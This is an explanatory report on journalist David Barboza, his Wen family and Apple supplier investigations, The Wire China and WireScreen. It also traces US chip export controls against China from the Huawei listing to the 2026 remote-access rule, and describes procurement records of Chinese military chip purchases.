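# David Barboza and The Wire China on US–China competition in AI and technology

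## Barboza's career and his views on US–China technology rivalry

David Barboza is an American business journalist who reported from China for The New York Times between 2004 and 2015 and then co-founded The Wire China, a weekly online magazine about the country's economy. His University of California San Diego profile, 21st Century China Center's *David Barboza*, lists him as chief executive of WireScreen, the magazine's sister company, which sells data on who owns Chinese companies and whom they deal with. Much of both businesses' work concerns US–China competition in technology.

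The US government conducts that contest largely through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Decoupling means separating the two economies or, more narrowly, only their technology sectors.

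Barboza came to these subjects through reporting on company finances. He joined the Times as a staff writer in 1997, covered the stock market and spent five years in Chicago as Midwest business correspondent before moving to China in 2004, according to The Wire China's biography, *David Barboza*. He ran the Shanghai bureau from 2008. Earlier, in 2002, he was part of a team named Pulitzer finalists for covering Enron, the American energy company that hid its debts in a web of partnerships. His best-known investigation in China involved a similar structure.

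### Tracing the Wen family's wealth

In the autumn of 2011, while researching an article on China's business elites, Barboza found that public records named the investors in tens of thousands of Chinese companies, both private and listed. Some of those investors were relatives of Wen Jiabao, then China's premier. He later wondered in Nieman Reports' *The State of Journalism in China* why he had taken so long to look. He thought that Western correspondents feared for their visas and that there were doubts about whether shareholder lists existed.

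The resulting article appeared on 26 October 2012 and found that Wen's relatives had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by David Barboza* reprints it with three companion articles and the paper's nomination letter. Together, these documents show step by step how the assets were traced.

Barboza's investigation started with Ping An Insurance, which had to publish filings before it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in 2004. The filings listed a shareholder called Taihong, a holding company registered in Wen's home town of Tianjin. Taihong had bought 79.9 million Ping An shares in December 2002 from the state shipping group Cosco and a Cosco subsidiary. A two-for-one split doubled the number of shares, and the holding came to about 3.2 percent of the insurer. In the ChinaFile interview *‘I Don’t Want to Think About Activating Change’*,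 Barboza called Ping An "my gateway into their assets" and doubted that he would have worked out the rest without it.

Taihong's records showed nearly three dozen individual shareholders over a decade, many of them relatives of Wen or former colleagues of his wife, Zhang Beili. Most held their stakes through intermediaries, which included more than a dozen investment vehicles. Across all the family's holdings, relatives were up to five steps removed from the operating business. The vehicles repeatedly changed their names and addresses, which is a large part of why the work took more than a year.

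Many people in China share the same name, so Barboza could not identify someone from a name on a register alone. He used government identity cards, showed the photographs on them to people who could confirm who they were, and read village gravestones to establish family ties. He was then able to trace $120 million of Ping An stock to Wen's mother, a retired schoolteacher who was then 90.

Finally, The Times valued the relatives' Ping An stake at as much as $2.2 billion in late 2007, the last time public documents disclosed it, and outside auditors verified the calculation. Jewellery, property, telecommunications and waste-treatment businesses made up much of the remainder. Most of the headline figure therefore came from a single stock priced near its peak, and a valuation from another year would have produced a different total. Four fifths of the assets belonged to relatives, such as Wen's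 mother and brother, whom the Communist Party's disclosure rules did not cover.

In companion articles, Barboza examined how the family had bought its shares so cheaply. Taihong paid about 40 cents a share, while the British bank HSBC had paid about $1.60 two months earlier. Ping An had also escaped a rule that would have broken it up, after its chairman wrote to appeal to Wen, who oversaw financial regulation as vice premier. Barboza then found a second buyer with similar connections, Dinghe Venture Capital, which relatives of the central bank governor Dai Xianglong helped control. Dinghe bought Ping An shares from Cosco on the same day as Taihong and at the same price, paying $55 million for a stake worth $3.1 billion by 2007.

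The records show whose names the shares were registered in, but not who received the money. Duan Weihong, the businesswoman who ran Taihong, said that the Ping An shares were hers and that she had borrowed other people's identities to hide the size of her holding. She said it was an accident that those people were the premier's relatives. That is hard to believe, since the process required their identity numbers and signatures, but holding shares on another's behalf is common in China and no filing could rule it out. Barboza found nothing in Wen's own name, and no evidence that Wen had intervened for Ping An or that anyone had broken the law.

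Before publication, Barboza called the relatives from Tokyo to get their response to the findings. According to the Center for the Study of Contemporary China's *Reporting from China*, he did so partly out of journalistic integrity and partly because he feared he had made a mistake. Some Hong Kong newspapers later claimed that Wen's enemies had given Barboza a box of documents. He replied that he had requested the records himself.

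Beijing's response began before the article appeared. According to the Times's nomination letter, a piece of advocacy, officials threatened Barboza with "war" and expulsion, security agents visited him, and his translator was repeatedly interrogated. The paper temporarily moved him to Japan. Chinese representatives met its publisher and executive editor in New York and insisted that they kill the story. Within minutes of publication, the authorities blocked the paper's English and Chinese websites, and for the next three years they refused visas to its new correspondents. Hackers seeking Barboza's sources attacked the Times's servers, and American experts traced the attack to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Wen himself asked the party leadership to investigate his family's dealings and publish the results.

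Barboza faced little direct pressure until 2015, when police stopped his car, searched his belongings at airports and came to his home. He told ChinaFile that the harassment was not why he left that year, and that he and his wife had planned the move long before and had waited only for the Times to get a visa for another reporter. The harassment does help explain why he has not gone back.

### Apple and Foxconn

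Barboza alone won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting, for his articles on Chinese leaders' families. He also shared in that year's prize for explanatory reporting, which went to the staff of the Times for the series The iEconomy. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *2013 Pulitzer Prizes* calls the series a "penetrating look into business practices by Apple and other technology companies". *Apple in China*, by the Fortune writer Elmer-DeWitt (2012), says Barboza, Charles Duhigg and Keith Bradsher led the reporting on Apple's Chinese suppliers.

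The opening article explained that Apple made its phones in Asia partly because labour was cheap, but also because the component suppliers there formed a large network that could respond quickly. The network's size and speed made the work unlikely to return to the United States. The second article, in January 2012, described unsafe and exhausting conditions for workers across the supply chain. It began with a man who died of burns after an explosion in May 2011 at a factory in Chengdu where Foxconn, Apple's main manufacturing partner, polished iPads.

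The team's article relied on interviews with more than three dozen current or former employees and contractors, according to Taipei Times (2012), which carried it. Half a dozen of them were current or former executives with first-hand knowledge of Apple's supplier responsibility group. The article credited Apple with a code of conduct, inspections and annual compliance reports. But one former executive in the group said that real change conflicted with secrecy and business goals, "and so there's only so far we can go". Apple received long summaries before publication and declined to comment.

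Its chief executive, Tim Cook, replied to his own staff instead. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Tim Cook blasts the New York Times’ report*, printed the message in full. Cook called any suggestion that Apple did not care "patently false and offensive", and cited a growing number of inspections, training for more than a million people and Apple's decision to let the Fair Labor Association make independent checks. He named no factual error but objected to what the article implied about Apple's motives, which interviews with former insiders could not prove or disprove.

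It is harder to judge whether the series changed anything. On the day the iPad article appeared, Elmer-DeWitt predicted that any effect would be hard to show. A year later, Goldsmith Awards' *2013 Finalist, Goldsmith Prize for Investigative Reporting* credited the series with better pay and conditions in China, an Apple promise to invest in American manufacturing and a congressional inquiry into technology companies' taxes. But a prize citation is weak evidence that the series caused these changes, and Apple was under pressure over its factories from several sources.

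Barboza wrote about Foxconn again in 2016, after he had left China, this time examining who paid for its plant in Zhengzhou. His article described "iPhone City", a factory in one of the poorest parts of the country that made half of the world's iPhones and could produce 500,000 a day. Brazeal's *iPhone City in Zhengzhou* (2017) notes that local government provided $1.5 billion in support and built large sections of the factory and housing for the workers. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Foxbots, Tax Breaks and Other Realities at China's 'iPhone City'* (2017) lists further help, including cheaper energy and transport, faster customs clearance and the city's own recruitment of workers for Foxconn.

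9to5Mac concluded that it would be difficult for a company to bring such manufacturing back to America. Lower American labour costs would not be enough, because somebody would also have to supply what Zhengzhou supplies. The Zhengzhou article relied on interviews and confidential government records, so it is harder to check than the Wen investigation, which a sceptical reader could retrace by requesting Ping An's filings.

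### From notebooks to a magazine

The idea for The Wire China came from Barboza's irritation with how newspapers treat their own research. In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, he said he had wondered for years what to do with the notes and documents he had collected. Most reporters throw theirs away once the story is out, so the next reporter on the subject has to do the work again. Barboza kept his, although this worried the Times's lawyers. He reasoned that if a newsroom saved and organised such material, its journalists could use it for later stories, and researchers and companies might pay for access, which would help fund the journalism.

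Barboza also saw a practical need for a service that combined a Chinese company's records from places such as the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong with its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A reporter may want all of these to understand one company, and he knew of no single service that provided them. The Times was initially interested and sent him to Harvard as a visiting fellow in 2016 to develop the idea, but it struggled to fit the project into its own systems. In 2019 he left the Times to build the service himself, with money from private investors and a good part of his savings.

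The magazine launched in April 2020, early in the pandemic, with a newsroom that had to work remotely. It publishes five or six pieces a week behind a paywall: a cover story of 3,000 to 5,000 words, news analysis, an interview, opinion, and a data feature called The Big Picture that often uses WireScreen's records. The Wire China has since added a podcast about the reporting behind its stories, and in 2023 it set up the China Books Review with the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The plan to sell the newsroom's data dates from the magazine's early days. USC U.S.-China Institute's *Conversation with David Barboza*, an announcement for a talk about the new publication, mentions it.

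Barboza no longer edits the magazine. *Ping An and the Wen Family*, a Wire China article that revisited the premier's family and its insurance shares, called him editor-in-chief, but Tom Mitchell and Andrew Peaple now do that job. Staff reporters and outside contributors write most of the articles, and Barboza's own recent contributions are mainly interviews. For instance, Barboza (2025) interviewed a fellow journalist in *Bob Davis on Broken Engagement* about a Wire China e-book of conversations with the people who made America's China policy. An article in the magazine is therefore poor evidence of Barboza's own views.

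### His views on the rivalry

Barboza shares few of his opinions, as a matter of principle. He told ChinaFile that a reporter who feels too strongly about a subject should probably avoid it, and that he did not want the thought of "activating change" even at the back of his mind. He compared his job to an educator's.

The fullest record of Barboza's opinions comes from two talks at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, both written up by their host, the school's Corporations and Society Initiative. *China's Rise*, about the January 2024 talk, quotes him at length. *Off the Record with David Barboza*, about the January 2026 talk, is nearly all paraphrase, so its emphasis may partly be the host's.

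In 2024 a student asked Barboza how he kept his integrity as a journalist on a subject so important to foreign policy. "I don't have all the answers and I'm not that opinionated," he said. He said his role was to do the research and interviews that help other people decide. He also has a commercial interest in export controls, because WireScreen's customers want to know whether a Chinese company poses a risk, and tighter American rules give them more reason to check. Nothing in either talk suggests that this interest shapes his views.

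Most of the 2024 talk was about the speed of China's rise. When Barboza arrived in China in 2004, the business stories were about outsourcing and copyright infringement. Twenty years later, China led in electric vehicles, had its own technology companies and could challenge the United States on several fronts. This had happened "way faster than anyone expected", he said. He had been hearing predictions of China's collapse since he moved there. None had come true, and he did not expect one to soon, though he granted the country had serious problems.

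Barboza mostly asked questions about the American controls. He discussed Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, on fraud charges at Washington's request. He said the case fed American fears about Chinese companies abroad and led to economic controls in the name of national security, while China replied that security was an excuse for holding back a competitor. "Is it really national security? Or is it competition?" he asked, without giving an answer. The question is hard to answer because a rule that keeps an advanced chip from a foreign army also keeps it from that country's companies, so one cannot infer the motive from the effect alone.

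By 2026 Barboza was arguing more firmly that an era of integration had given way to one of confrontation, and that the most important competition was over technology and ideas. He meant research, intellectual property and the movement of talented people as much as AI, semiconductors and robotics, which puts American universities close to the centre of the contest.

He also thought full decoupling implausible. The two countries rely on each other for pharmaceutical ingredients, chemicals, batteries and electronics, and in his view the main difficulty is how each can address its security worries while they remain dependent on each other. This argument against a general separation leaves open whether Washington can cut China off from a few products, such as the most advanced chips, and someone who accepts it could still favour strict controls on those.

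When an audience member in 2026 raised the conduct of American companies in China, Barboza rejected the word "treason" for their strategies and accused them of something closer to naivety. He said many multinationals had underestimated both China's capacity to innovate and the danger of concentrating factories and know-how under a government that can use them as leverage. The host's account includes no company names, but a single plant that makes half of the world's iPhones is a plausible example.

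By the second talk, Barboza had dropped the open question about motives and added a judgement about corporate mistakes. He had treated Taiwan as one dispute among several in 2024, but in 2026 he treated it as a planning problem. He said nobody can know whether China will invade, but both sides prepare as if it might, and he doubted that ordinary Americans grasp how much a war would disrupt. The moderators' questions may explain some of these changes, since the first asked about China's possible collapse and the second about near-term risks. Between the talks, in September 2025, he also appeared on the NatSec Tech podcast. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *David Barboza on the Complexities of China's Business Ecosystem* (2025) describes a conversation about mapping business networks and finding ties to sanctioned organisations, which is more about WireScreen's methods than about policy.

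Neither Stanford account records any remark by Barboza on AI safety, in the sense of harm from AI systems themselves. Both mention AI as one of the fields in which the United States and China compete. The lack of a remark in these two accounts is weak evidence that he has no view on AI safety.

Barboza told the 2026 audience that access for foreign reporters worsened after the late 2000s, and faster once Xi Jinping took power, as surveillance and expulsions made reporting on the ground far harder. Meanwhile, academic research, corporate records and open datasets have multiplied. He advised checking these sources against one another and trusting them less the more the state cares about them, which makes some economic statistics more suspect than a company filing.

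The filings have also become harder to get. After the Wen articles, Barboza expected the growth of Chinese business abroad to keep making company records more accessible, and wrote that there was "no easy way to turn back the clock". In the ChinaFile interview, after he had left China, he listed new restrictions on corporate records among the reasons so few similar investigations had followed.

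## What officials told the magazine about chip export controls

The Wire China's reporters can find a company's owner in its filings, but to learn why a government adopted a policy, they have mostly asked the people who made it. In *Walling Off China*, Noah Berman and Eliot Chen (2025) traced the history of American chip controls through interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Many spoke anonymously because they were describing internal deliberations or feared reprisals from the current administration.

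Officials can credibly describe what they wanted and whom they argued with, particularly when several of them give the same account. Many of them designed the controls, so they are poor judges of whether the controls worked. Anonymity makes this problem worse because readers cannot tell which speakers have a reputation to protect.

### From the Huawei listing to the rules of October 2022

In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, but the effect was much smaller than officials had promised. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that suppliers got around the listing by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. A factory in Taiwan could therefore go on making Huawei's chips.

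Washington closed this gap in 2020 with an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. The Commerce Department could now stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) from selling chips to Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States. The administration also put China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), on the Entity List. It pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

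Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, credits the work on ASML to Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and the people around him. In Berman's interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), Estevez described the Biden controls as a continuation of what the first Trump administration had started. Pottinger, who had been a reporter in China before entering government, came to think that American leaders had deluded themselves in expecting trade to change how Beijing governed, according to The Wire China's *Matthew Pottinger on Flipping the U.S.-China Paradigm on Its Head* (2022).

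Meanwhile, a small group of analysts outside government saw that the new rule could do far more than punish one company. Some worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, where Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan co-authored reports that urged tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Others worked for a commission on AI set up by Congress, which recommended controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. By then, several of them had jobs in the Biden administration. They had instructions from the transition onwards to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment, and they extended the plan to AI chips.

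Several former officials told Berman and Chen that Chhabra became a key architect of the policy. One said his team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) lists him as the head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers.

Former officials recalled that Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow and told his staff to "use a scalpel". But four people said he told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

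Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly promised a "small yard, high fence" but also said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Bob Davis asked him about the apparent contradiction. Sullivan answered that the controls covered only a few technologies with military uses, and that the large lead applied to those. He also said that keeping the controls narrow was partly meant to show Beijing that Washington could do more but was choosing not to, so China should be careful about how hard it retaliated. China responded by restricting exports of germanium and gallium, a response Sullivan called "quite manageable".

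Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about to begin full production of its H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. But talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. In August the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. Later that month officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. One former official said the Chinese exercises "clarified" the need for speed, but denied that the controls were a response to them. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and it suits an administration that did not want the controls to look like retaliation.

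The full rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department would deny licences by default. In a late-2023 interview with Chen, Allen estimated that the rules covered only about one percent of the world's chip sales. He still considered them a reversal of decades of policy, because many of them applied to the whole country instead of to named companies or military buyers. The rules also cut off spare parts for machines already in Chinese factories. Officials expected this to force SMIC to shut down or shrink its advanced production, but SMIC kept its factory running and improved its chips.

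### Closing the gaps and persuading the allies

The 2022 rules had a flaw that Nvidia quickly exploited. A chip fell under the ban only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with full processing power and a data connection just under the limit. Allen thought the slower connection did little to hinder Chinese AI developers.

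In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection limit, so processing power alone could get a chip banned. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimetre of silicon, which makes it harder to replace one large chip with many small ones. The new rules banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and they also covered the overseas facilities of companies headquartered there. Nvidia designed another, weaker chip, the H20.

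Berman and Chen's sources described an argument over this revision that was not visible in the published rule. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, supported much of the tightening. But her department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person said, and the other agencies and the White House refused. A former senior Commerce official thought Nvidia might have influenced where officials set the limit if it had not opposed any limit at all.

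Makers of chipmaking equipment lobbied more successfully. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that American restrictions helped their foreign rivals, but they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrow rules would work. They kept a great deal of business in China, and one person familiar with the talks thought this "may actually have been a mistake".

Their complaint about foreign rivals was serious, because a ban on American machines achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy Dutch or Japanese ones. Washington still acted before its allies, which Estevez called a "down payment" to show them that America would bear costs of its own. In January 2023, Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts and gave them three arrows stitched to white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both governments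 had agreed to join the controls.

The officials disagree about how equal the result was. Berman and Chen report that American rules remained stricter about which companies and tools to restrict and about servicing machines in China. Estevez, who helped negotiate the agreement, told Berman that the negotiators had "achieved close to parity", and that stopping major repairs mattered more than stopping routine servicing, which Chinese engineers could do themselves. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan agreed both because it feared that China would use AI for military purposes and because it would rather lose sales than clash with the United States.

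### The diffusion rule and the H20 deal

By late 2024, officials worried that China was getting chips through other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which regulated sales of AI chips worldwide. Estevez said that a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with the United States could buy more chips than it was likely to need. In return, the company had to protect the chips against theft and hacking and control who used them remotely.

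Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, a Biden defence official who worked on it, said that the more American chips there are abroad, the more likely some are to reach China, but that tighter limits leave markets that Chinese companies could fill.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, demanded the rule's removal in May 2025, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. Estevez disputes this, saying the administration only announced that it would not enforce the rule, which is "still on the books". This matters because an unenforced rule is easier to revive than a repealed one.

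The second Trump administration also began to lift export controls in exchange for concessions. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software after China suspended sales of rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets. It lifted the restriction in July, when Beijing agreed to resume some sales. In August it reversed its ban on the H20 and a comparable chip from Advanced Micro Devices in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By the end of the month it had not made this arrangement a formal rule, and Nvidia expected to ship some licensed chips without paying.

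Some officials told Berman and Chen that this resulted from a vacuum, not a new strategy. The White House had closed the National Security Council directorate that helped design the Biden controls. BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Three people said its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could appeal to the president directly. Two analysts recognised Nvidia's own argument when Trump called the H20 "obsolete".

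A Trump official argued the opposite, saying the policy was tighter than it looked because the government had put a licence requirement on a chip Biden had left uncontrolled. That was true of the H20 on paper, although Biden officials insisted they would have banned it eventually.

Former officials have reasons to speak badly of their successors, but lost staff and closed offices are easier to verify than motives. Liz Cannon, who ran a Commerce office for Chinese technology such as internet-connected cars, also spoke on the record, telling Berman in *Liz Cannon on How the U.S. Government Considers Chinese Tech* that BIS had lost "a tremendous number of people". She said the bureau had struggled to use its powers without upsetting the trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in October 2025. Cannon had wanted a more aggressive policy and left in 2026 after Kessler decided to put a political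 appointee in her job.

### The H200 and the rule of November 2026

Later in 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Allen had predicted in 2023 that a Republican administration would keep the controls, and Sullivan had assumed the same when he left office. Estevez said he and his former colleagues had listed looser controls among the greatest risks. He said he would not have approved the H200, which he called "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

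Nvidia had to send its H200 chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in testimony to Congress in July 2026, he described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

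China had also become an obstacle. It admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under case-by-case import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then grew quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company's forecast included no more such sales. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

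The day before Kress spoke, a new rule on remote access took effect. Remote access lets a Chinese company rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use chips it could not legally import. Estevez had told Berman in June that this worried him more than smuggling, which he thought too small to supply the number of chips Chinese companies need. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences.

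Eighteen months after it dropped the diffusion rule, the administration was again regulating chips in third countries to keep them from China. It also bypassed its own experts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This fits what Berman and Chen's sources had said a year earlier about the bureau's marginal role in its own policy.

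Congress may tighten export controls further. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Estevez opposes one such bill, the Match Act, because a blanket rule would leave American negotiators with nothing to offer. He also said that some governments used to prefer an American order to an agreement, because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

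### What the controls were for, and whether they worked

Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan who left the administration in August 2025, told Berman and Chen that the official military argument for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks China's army will get the computing power it wants whether or not Nvidia can sell the H20 there, so the controls mainly affect ordinary companies and consumers. Estevez maintains that AI will determine how armies command, supply and fight, and compares an advanced chip to better radar.

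In 2024, Barboza asked students whether the aim of the controls is security or competition. The interviews are better evidence of that aim than the rules are. Biden's remark about the jugular gives Ball some support, but Ball's argument is about the controls' effect, and officials can sincerely pursue a military aim with a policy that mostly hurts businesses. The rare-earth bargain is clearer evidence of an economic motive, though only for the Trump administration.

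Estevez claims less for the controls than some of their supporters do. He calls them "a time-based tool" that slows China until it can make equally good chips, after which they serve no purpose. He says China has not reached that point, though he no longer has access to the intelligence he saw in office. Chinese companies must link together more chips of lower quality, which costs more and uses more power.

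His position is hard to test. If Chinese AI models fall behind, the controls seem to have worked, and if the models keep up, he can say they would have done even better without the controls. Sullivan's argument is weaker. He told Davis that China wants the restrictions removed "because they are effective", but a government may also object to a rule that costs it money and changes little. He was more convincing when he pointed to America's large lead in computing power and said the effect on AI itself was still uncertain.

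Nvidia argues that the controls "enriched Huawei" and brought no benefit, because Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones. Critics also say the controls spurred China to become self-sufficient. Estevez replies that Beijing announced that goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the controls, and that nothing Washington did "would have changed that course".

Allen's evidence supports only half of this. In 2019, three years before Biden's rules, the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory had 800 people working full time on removing American suppliers. But Allen thinks American threats accelerated the effort, while loose rules let China keep buying the equipment it needed. He considers that combination worse than selling almost everything or almost nothing. Beijing's slow approval of the H200 also suggests access to American chips would not end its drive for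 self-sufficiency, although years of controls had given it good reason not to rely on those chips.

Critics also say that lost Chinese sales leave American companies with less money for research. Estevez answered by quoting Raimondo's line that "Democracy is good for business", which hardly addresses the criticism. Berman and Chen's figures are a better reply, at least for Nvidia. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, but its sales there almost tripled. If both figures are right, its total revenue grew more than fourfold. Nvidia might have earned even more without the controls, but it was not short of research money. The figures can't show whether the controls reduced research money for equipment makers, whose Chinese customers were buying early to build up stocks.

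Khan, who helped design the Biden rules, worries more about how many chips China can buy than about how powerful each one is. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said that even with half its performance removed, the chip would outperform the H100. Khan told Berman and Chen that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

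## What company and procurement records show about chips reaching China

Chinese buyers publish some of the evidence that restricted chips still get into China. Universities and military units often post a notice asking for bids on equipment, and later another naming the winner. WireScreen collects these procurement records and links them to data on who owns the suppliers.

### How WireScreen connects the records

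The method grew out of the Wen investigation, which Barboza had to do by hand. WireScreen's *About Us* lists business registrations, shareholder disclosures, stock-exchange filings, procurement notices, patents and court filings among the company's sources. WireScreen says it can trace every connection in its database to an original document.

WireScreen joins these records using the unified social credit code, an identification number Chinese authorities give every registered organisation. It uses the codes to trace shareholdings from a company to its owners, and then to their owners, and flags any that appear on an American restriction list. If an unknown firm wins a military contract, an analyst can look up who is behind it, what else they own and which other buyers they supply.

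Companies can also have ties that shareholder lists don't show. In The Wire China, Noah Berman described the case of Changkuai Computing, which Nvidia names as a partner. Changkuai's website uses a registration number that belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. Changkuai's ten recent patent applications all name the same three inventors, and those three names also appear on patents from Sugon, a supercomputer maker that is Hygon's top shareholder and is also on the list. One shared name would mean little in China, as Barboza learned when he traced Wen's relatives, but the same three names appearing together are unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that Changkuai and Sugon share staff, though they don't show that either company owns the other.

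In 2023, three Chinese data providers restricted foreign access to company records, including shareholding structures, to meet an internet regulator's requirements, according to *Auditing the Auditors*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. These restrictions probably make WireScreen's database more valuable to its customers and its results harder for others to reproduce.

### The subsidiaries that the Entity List missed

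Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied only to organisations the Commerce Department had named and their branches that were not legally separate. A listed company could register a new subsidiary, which could buy American goods until the department noticed and listed it too.

Eliot Chen measured this gap for The Wire China in July 2025, when the department was still drafting a rule to close it. Using WireScreen's data, he counted more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries of Huawei and SMIC that the rule could affect. SMIC had set up two of its largest subsidiaries, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, after the department listed it in December 2020. The rule could also have covered two private schools that SMIC founded for its employees' children. Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement, had warned that one part of a company may threaten national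 security while another does not.

The department published the Affiliates Rule that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50 percent. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent, so an American exporter must treat the designer as if it were on the list. If the second owner cut its stake to 15 percent, the total would fall to 45 percent and the automatic restriction would end. The exporter would still have to investigate, because the bureau treats a large minority stake as a warning sign.

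Chen found that SMIC held 49.5 percent of UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking. UNIC's other major shareholder was the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, which was 12.6 percent owned by Wise Road Capital, a company on the Entity List. Chen multiplied Wise Road's stake in Unigroup by Unigroup's stake in UNIC, which added about six percentage points and brought the listed companies' share of UNIC to 55.7 percent. The department had not yet published the definition that would determine whether such an indirect stake counted.

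Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that companies could get around the rule by quickly restructuring to fall below the 50 percent threshold, because in practice a 1 percent stake can give control. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also expected American exporters to avoid sales that the rule allowed.

WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities affected by the rule, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The company called this a more than fifteenfold increase, which overstates the practical change. Its total includes businesses that cannot buy anything because they have closed or lost their registration. It also includes affiliates of organisations on two other restriction lists, while the 1,300 come from the Entity List alone. Only about a third of the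 listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold.

As of December 2026, the rule is suspended. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the bureau suspended it that November for a year as part of a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027. WireScreen's 20,000 companies are therefore ones the rule would cover if it returned. While the rule is suspended, the department must again list subsidiaries one by one, although the countrywide limits on advanced chips still apply.

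### What the Chinese military asked for

Ownership records can identify a supplier but don't show what it sells or to whom. To find out, John Costello, a former White House cyber official who works for WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip model, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA.

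Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other model. The H100 appears in 58, and Nvidia's versions for China, the A800 and H800, appear in 70 and 17. These totals do not measure how often the military got around the controls, because some of the requests came before Washington restricted the chips. The A800 records, for example, date from the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could legally sell that chip in China.

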